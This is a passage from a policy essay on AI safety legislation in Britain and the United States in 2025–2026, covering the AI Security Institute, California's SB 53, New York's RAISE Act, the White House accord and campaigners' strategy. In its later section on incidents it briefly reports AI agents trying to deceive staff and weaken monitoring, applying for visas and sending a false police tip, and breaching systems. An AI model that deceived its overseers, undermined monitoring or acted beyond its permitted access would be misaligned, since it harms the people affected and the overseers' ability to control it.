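Ministers repeatedly mentioned the institute when asked about legislation. In October 2025 a peer asked whether it would gain binding regulatory functions. Baroness Lloyd, answering for the government in *AI Security Institute* (2025), described its research and said existing regulators should deal with most AI systems. In July 2026 a minister answered a Lords question about AI legislation by mentioning a bill to promote growth. The minister added, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), that "through our world-leading AI Security Institute" the government had the best understanding of what models could do.

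These ministers said they were not regulating developers directly because existing regulators could handle AI where people used it, and they presented the institute as a source of advice for those regulators. None of them said that the institute made a law unnecessary, but they could cite it when they had no bill. Without the institute, they would have had to say that the government was relying on existing regulators, most of which could not test an unreleased model.

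The delay had other causes too. Newspapers reported in 2025 that ministers wanted to stay close to the Trump administration, which opposed strict AI rules, and later that they preferred a broader bill that would also cover copyright. Kraus attributes the wider retreat from AI safety among democracies to American influence, competition with China, lobbying by companies and growing evidence that AI was useful and profitable. He notes that France had turned against strict European rules in 2023, before Trump's re-election. These pressures would have discouraged a British law even without the institute.

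### A substitute for law, or evidence for one

No study cited here measured the institute's effect on any of this, so the evidence is the order of events and what politicians said. Labour promised a law after the institute opened, which counts against the simplest version of the substitution argument. If the institute had satisfied the demand for a law, Labour would have had little reason to promise one.

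A narrower version is more plausible, given how voluntary programmes affected officials in Malhotra and colleagues' experiments. Companies were sharing their models and fixing some of the faults the institute found, which could have persuaded ministers that the problem was being dealt with while campaigners remained as worried as before. The effect would then be a delayed bill rather than a smaller movement. Ministers' answers fit this explanation, but they would fit equally well if ministers had dropped the bill for economic reasons and mentioned the institute because it sounded better.

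Leicht made the opposite case in December 2024. He thought advocates had created organised opposition by pushing for binding law too early, when the worst dangers were still hypothetical. Institutes provoked much less resistance. He expected them to build credibility, so that their recommendations would carry weight when the risks became more concrete. He admitted that his argument would be weaker if AI became dangerous without warning.

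Events in Britain have supported part of his forecast. Parliamentarians began to use the institute's findings against the government. Westminster Brief records an exchange in the Lords in which a minister said that the institute would inform existing regulators, and a peer replied by quoting the institute's own warning of a possible "catastrophic, irreversible loss of control". Critics could also cite a trend in the institute's measurements. In December 2025 it estimated that the length of some cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling about every eight months, and by May 2026 it had shortened that estimate to five months.

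The clearest example came on 30 November 2026, when Burnham appeared before the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other parliamentary committees. He read out parts of a letter that the institute had sent him that weekend. The institute's staff believed, with high uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. LBC's *Burnham warns AI could cause ‘significant harm’ without new rules* reports that he called for guardrails and announced a new Cabinet committee on AI. The campaign group ControlAI had written much the same letter, but Burnham had rejected the bill that its supporters asked him to back.

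Burnham was also influenced by a cyber attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which happened at about the same time as the letter and which he said AI tools had enabled. The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* quotes a commentator who thought it had taken both to get him "truly exercised" about AI. The institute's warning became public in this way because the prime minister chose to read it aloud.

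Leicht's forecast has been less accurate in the United States. The American body cannot build public credibility with unpublished reports, and critics told the Associated Press they feared officials might alter or mute its findings to suit the technology industry. Leicht had noticed that the institute was politically vulnerable and wanted advocates to do more to protect it. The contrast with Britain suggests that a weak body helps campaigners only while it can publish its findings, and an administration can stop publication without repealing any law.

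Critics of the British arrangement have also changed their demands. In 2025 they mostly wanted powers for the institute itself. In November 2026 the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee recommended a separate regulator that could pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, ministers would decide which risks were acceptable, the institute would supply evidence and the regulator would enforce the rules. The committee had concluded from three years of voluntary testing that the institute did its work well but that this was not enough.

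Burnham's own proposals are mainly international. He wants other governments to agree safeguards, including transparency about risks and independent checks on developers, at the G20 summit in Manchester in November 2027. The Commons committee had also asked ministers to pursue such an agreement, but warned them not to let it delay safeguards at home.

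## American AI laws and the White House accord, 2025 to 2026

While the federal institute lost staff and stopped publishing, American states passed their first laws on frontier models, the most advanced AI models. In the autumn of 2026 the White House added a voluntary agreement and a task force. None of these measures requires a company to show that a model is safe before releasing it. Campaigners mostly asked for more afterwards, but a series of alarming incidents and a congressional election make it hard to tell how much the measures influenced those demands.

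### What the state laws require

California's legislature first passed a much stronger bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down, take safety steps before training it, undergo a yearly outside audit, and report safety incidents within 72 hours. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. According to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), he objected that the bill set strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether anyone used the model in high-risk settings.

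Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by state senator Scott Wiener. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. It also protects employees who report serious dangers. The Attorney General enforces the law (Morrison Foerster, 2025). Violations, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, carry a penalty of up to $1 million each, according to an analysis for the California Legislature. However, SB 53 doesn't let the state decide what a company commits to in its framework, and neither the Attorney General nor the Office of Emergency Services can use it to stop a release.

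The public will learn little from the incident reports, because the California bill exempts them from the state's public records law. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the emergency office must instead produce a yearly summary of anonymised, combined information from January 2027.

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act with mandatory safety duties and penalties of up to $30 million. Governor Kathy Hochul then replaced the legislature's text with wording close to California's, according to *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order*, a newsletter article that accuses the industry of weakening a series of safety measures. The final law lowers the maximum penalty to $3 million and gives companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. It also creates an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to assess large developers and publish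 yearly reports. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to WXXI News.

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors. SB 813 lets California designate independent organisations to verify AI systems, and AB 1405 requires anyone who audits such systems for compliance with state law to register. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* describes strict rules on independence, such as a ban on auditors evaluating their own earlier work. Developers don't have to hire an auditor, but they may want to, because under one of the laws an audit can help reduce their legal liability for harm.

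| Measure | Binding duties on developers | Largest penalty | Outside auditor | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Publish a safety framework and follow it; report incidents; protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation | None | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar, with faster incident reports | $3 million | None | January 2027 |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (California) | None; the duties fall on auditors | None for developers | Optional | Register compulsory for auditors from January 2029 |
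| White House accord | None | None | Each company chooses its own | Signed September 2026 |
| Super Intelligence Force | None in its charter meeting; it demands incident reports | None announced | None | First met October 2026 |

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by making audits compulsory, but the auditor checks a company's safety framework, not its models. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* objects that a company could write a framework that ignores a known risk and still pass.

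### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Earlier in 2026 the White House had invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch President Trump sign an executive order. The order would have had the government review each new frontier model for up to 90 days before its release, if the developer agreed. Trump cancelled the ceremony by the next morning. By then he had spoken to Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Elon Musk of xAI, and his adviser David Sacks had called the order unnecessary.

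The accord of 29 September gives the government even less to do. Trump signed it with the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Each company agreed to four layers of control:

1. Monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking.
2. Give an internal team the job of checking that the monitoring works.
3. Bring in an independent outside auditor or evaluator.
4. Put an independent committee of the board in charge of the whole arrangement.

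Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) describes the agreement as voluntary, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor or testing method. The agreement does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" (quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, 2026).

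In December officials and the companies agreed that each company would hire its auditor by the end of 2026 and have minimum standards for its controls a month later, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Earlier promises are a reason for caution. Sixteen companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House in 2023. When researchers scored the companies on those commitments two years later, the average was 52 per cent, and eleven scored zero on securing the files that contain their models.

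On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle AI. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study cyber attacks, biological risks and control of models. It also warned companies that it would not tolerate delays in reporting incidents. But its members did not discuss new laws or rules at their first meeting, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

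On this evidence the Force has no decision powers, though some of its members have them elsewhere. Andrew Ferguson, one of its vice chairs, also chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, so a company that ignores the Force may still have to answer to the Commission. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Commission subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic in October for documents about their recent incidents.

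### First step or substitute

Supporters of SB 53 called it a critical first step, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Newsom recommended it to other states as a blueprint. One of the lobby groups that had fought the 2024 bill, the Chamber of Progress, whose backers include Amazon, Meta and Google, said SB 53 "does not impose any meaningful safety duty". *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* treats that remark as confirmation that the law was a substitute written to suit the industry.

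Wiener's later career slightly supports the first-step view. He won election to Congress in November 2026, and his federal programme includes independently verified safety standards and fines for breaking them, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The weaker law therefore did not persuade him to give up on outside checks. But he is a legislator, so his actions are little evidence of whether ordinary supporters stayed active.

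The people who signed the White House accord disagreed about what it was. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were accepting responsibility (Basu, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, 2026). Zuckerberg wrote that the commitments "should give people more confidence" in the technology, which comes close to saying openly what Edelman thought official symbols do. David Robinson, who had recently left a senior post on OpenAI's safety team, told the Associated Press that the accord was "no substitute for hard law" (*In Silicon Valley, AI founders Cheer Trump AI Self-Regulation*, 2026).

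Early polls suggest it did not reassure many voters. Within two weeks of the signing, Marketplace's *Trump names his new AI task force the "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) cited a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which most voters said Trump and Congress did not take AI risks seriously. In an exit poll at the November elections, 56 per cent said AI and data centres were a crucial or major factor in their vote. Because the question combined the two issues, some of those voters were probably thinking of their electricity bills.

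Organised groups also asked for more. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress, the Tech Oversight Project, a watchdog, called for hearings and new laws on AI. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wanted compulsory incident reports, legal liability, and government authority to stop the deployment of catastrophically risky models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also describes a new AI safety caucus of more than two dozen House members.

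The main federal bill changed in the same direction. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. As introduced, it would also have stopped states from adding their own requirements on transparency, audits and incident reports. In November one of its two sponsors, Lori Trahan, proposed to let stricter state laws stand and to require more reporting. This suggests that the accord had not satisfied Congress, since satisfied sponsors would probably have trimmed the bill.

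But the accord was not the only cause of this. It was signed after months of incidents, and voters then replaced the majority in Congress. The accord also did not cause earlier bills to fail. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Republican senators blocked attempts to rush two AI safety bills through the Senate in September, before the accord was signed at the end of that month.

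### When companies back the bill

The industry was divided over these measures, as the railroads had been in 1887. OpenAI and Anthropic backed the Illinois audit bill, and OpenAI also backed California's two auditor laws while asking Congress for mandatory national requirements. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the Californian laws because it feared a separate set of rules for one state.

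By the summer of 2026, the debate also covered how fast AI should be developed. *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter, came out in July, and in September Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow its development of AI. OpenAI then joined Anthropic in pledging to do so. The pledge goes further than anything in the accord, but it also depends on the companies that made it.

Anthropic's own draft for a federal law, which Politico obtained in October, shows why campaigners examine such support closely. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a court to block a model only if there was a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, from a few listed causes. It would also have overridden some state laws, including SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, said the draft could make dangerous models harder to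 block than they already were. Anthropic replied that it would revise the language on state laws and reconsider the thresholds.

Harvard had similarly supported a federal law on genetic engineering in 1977, but only if it overrode local rules in cities such as Cambridge. A company can sincerely want national rules and still want no others. Anthropic's quick retreat suggests that advocates could still influence the details, at least with a firm that had built its reputation on safety.

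### Whether to accept a weak body

One argument for accepting a weak law such as SB 53 is that Newsom had already vetoed the strong bill, so Californians who rejected SB 53 might have ended up with no law at all. Another is that a weak law prepares for a better one. There is still no generally accepted test of whether a frontier model is safe to release, and without one a licensing agency would have little basis for its decisions. Registered auditors and state officials who read incident reports could help develop such a test. In 2024, Leicht made a related argument for testing institutes.

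Supporters of this view can also point out that California kept adding to its law. It dropped outside audits from the 2025 Act, then began to organise a profession of auditors in 2026. Nine days after signing the auditor laws, Newsom ordered officials to speed up their implementation and to consider placing verifiers inside AI companies and creating a "kill switch". Several ideas from the vetoed bill had therefore returned within two years, though the incidents of 2026 were probably a large part of the reason.

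Advocates who would hold out for stronger laws can cite New York. Its legislature had passed real safety duties, but the governor could turn to California's weaker law as a replacement. California's first step thus seems to have limited what New York enacted. These advocates also doubt that weak bodies last long enough to train anyone. President Biden's 2023 order required reports from developers of the most powerful models, and Trump revoked it after one year and 82 days. Brennan, Kak and Myers West also object that weak rules make the industry look legitimate.

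Their other argument concerns pre-emption, a federal law's power to override state laws. A weak federal law may stop states from passing stronger ones, whereas a weak state law leaves other states free to do so. In June 2026 a draft bill in the House proposed suspending state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the bill did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, and 203 state lawmakers from 42 states opposed the suspension. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, later said of a similar provision that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

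Nuclear history gives some support to both sides. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, the historian Elisabeth Röhrlich discusses the International Atomic Energy Agency, which Sam Altman of OpenAI has cited as a precedent. Governments took more than a decade after the war to create the agency, and they adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most reliable ones. That helps the case for accepting what is available. But Röhrlich also describes President Eisenhower's proposal for the agency as partly an attempt to legitimise nuclear technology and draw public attention away from its military side. She takes no position on the AI dispute and warns against simple analogies.

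A little arithmetic helps to show where the two sides disagree. Let a strong law be worth 1 and no law 0. Call the value of the weak law *w*, the chance of eventually getting a strong law by holding out *p*, and the chance after accepting the weak law *q*. If a strong law would replace the weak one, accepting is better when:

*w + (1 − w) × q > p*

If the weak law is worth 0.1 and holding out has a 40 per cent chance of success, accepting is the better choice as long as *q* is above about 33 per cent. Getting some protection now is worth a drop of a few percentage points in the chance of success, but not a drop of half.

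If a weak federal law pre-empts useful state laws, *w* can fall below zero. At −0.1, accepting the law would make sense only if *q* exceeded about 45 per cent, which means the law would have to improve the chances of a stronger one. The formula leaves out delay, which matters a great deal here because, according to Robinson, the time between generations of AI models is now measured in weeks. Shippers got a railroad commission in 1887, but Congress did not give it power over rates until 1906. Civil rights groups waited seven years for a stronger employment commission.

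The case for accepting a law is therefore strongest for laws like SB 53, which allow others, and the case for refusing is strongest for weak federal laws that prevent others. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, took roughly this position when he told the same panel as Fiefia that Congress should find the strongest state protections and match them.

Holding out for a better bill can occasionally work quickly. In October, Senate Democrats blocked a bill on the energy costs of data centres, calling it toothless. On 9 November, the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a broader bill that includes protection for electricity customers. The second bill already existed and an election came between the votes, so this is only weak evidence that those who hold out can still get something.

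### What is different about AI

AI is changing much faster than railroads or factory smoke did. An inspector who learned about rail freight in 1887 could still use most of that knowledge in 1906, but auditors who join California's register in 2029 may face systems very different from those of 2026. This weakens the argument for starting small and building up, but it also weakens the argument for strong, detailed laws, because any fixed test might soon be out of date.

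Incidents have also kept the issue in the news. In October alone, OpenAI disclosed another hack of an Australian government website and reported that its agents had tried to deceive staff and weaken its monitoring. Anthropic revealed that its agents had tried to apply for visas on a State Department website and had sent a false homicide tip to police in Philadelphia. New incidents every few weeks give people a reason to pay attention again, whereas Downs expected attention to fade as the public grew bored or discouraged.

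How long this lasts depends partly on who hears about the incidents. The test ban treaty moved nuclear explosions underground, out of public view, and public concern fell even though testing continued. A confidential reporting system could reduce concern about AI incidents in the same way. Emil Michael, another vice chair of the Force, is building a system to give the government early warning of breaches. If companies report to officials and stop telling the public, campaigners will have less evidence to show people, even though officials will know more.

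Campaigners also face unusually rich opponents. *Three Calls Killed America's Latest AI Safety Order* puts the industry's network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections, at $140 million. One of them ran attack ads against a sponsor of the RAISE Act. The White House also opposed Fiefia's AI bill, telling Utah's senate leader in February that it was "unfixable". The bill died, but Fiefia then beat a sitting state senator in his party's primary by 69.5 to 30.5 per cent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

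Hardly anyone has a legal right to complain, which is perhaps the most important difference from the employment case. SB 53 protects employees who report dangers, but it creates nothing like the charge form that NAACP members explained in churches in 1965. Many people harmed by an AI system may not know it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has called for a legal duty to tell people when a rogue agent breaches their systems, according to ASPI's technology news digest *Ukraine’s drones hit three Yandex data centres* (2026). Two bills in Congress would let victims of hacking by AI agents sue. Without such rights, organisers have no simple action to ask each supporter to take, and the movement depends more on news coverage.

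### What the earlier cases predict

These measures are too recent to judge. By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, the accord was little more than two months old, and the RAISE Act had not taken effect. The earlier cases still provide a basis for predictions, each with a condition and a sign to look for.

| If | Then expect | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Official reports are public and specific (railroads, employment) | Campaigners use them to demand more | Bills and testimony that quote California's or New York's yearly reports |
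| People cannot check whether the accord works (Edelman) | Less support for a law, without any real improvement | Polls in which people overestimate what the accord requires |
| Congress gives victims a right to sue or complain (employment, pollution) | More activity by individuals and lawyers | Numbers of complaints and lawsuits |
| Congress deals with the most visible grievance first (test ban) | The coalition splits | Data-centre groups stop working with AI safety groups |
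| Politicians adopt a ban on superintelligence as a slogan (nuclear freeze) | A vaguer demand and more lobbying | Weaker definitions and wider exceptions in later versions of the bills |
| Incidents stop or disappear from view (fallout, Downs) | Less public attention, whatever the Force does | News coverage in months without a disclosure |

The prediction about data centres may be the first that anyone can test. Voters passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres in November 2026, and far more people took part than AI safety groups have ever organised. Someone who voted for such a measure may care about noise, water or electricity prices and have no opinion on superintelligence. If Congress passes the energy bill, many of these voters will have what they wanted, as parents worried about strontium in milk did after 1963. The AI safety groups would then lose allies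 because Congress had made a real concession on other people's concerns.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's bill to ban superintelligence is also a starting point for the prediction about slogans. Representative Ted Lieu has a narrower bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down dangerous AI systems. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers only systems that companies offer to others, and only incidents outside structured testing. The breach of Hugging Face began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to it. If Congress passed Lieu's bill as the answer to that breach, supporters could reasonably think they had won more than they had.

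Trump also gave the Force the task of coordinating the government's contact with consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Groups that took part would show signs of co-optation if they dropped public demands they had made before, while similar groups outside kept making them. Attending the Force's meetings would not be enough evidence on its own.

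The Force's 120 days end in mid-February 2027, and it may then behave much like a British public inquiry. Sulitzeanu-Kenan's results suggest that news coverage will fall at about its usual rate while the Force works. If its findings are published, reporters and campaigners would have an occasion to return to the subject.

Attention to AI was probably near a peak in late 2026, so some decline in 2027 is likely even if the accord and the Force have no effect. Britain is a rough comparison, because the same companies and many of the same incidents make news there but its government has signed no such accord. If campaigning fell clearly more steeply in America than in Britain, that would be some evidence that the White House measures had calmed people. The comparison would be much less useful if Britain passed a strong law of its own.
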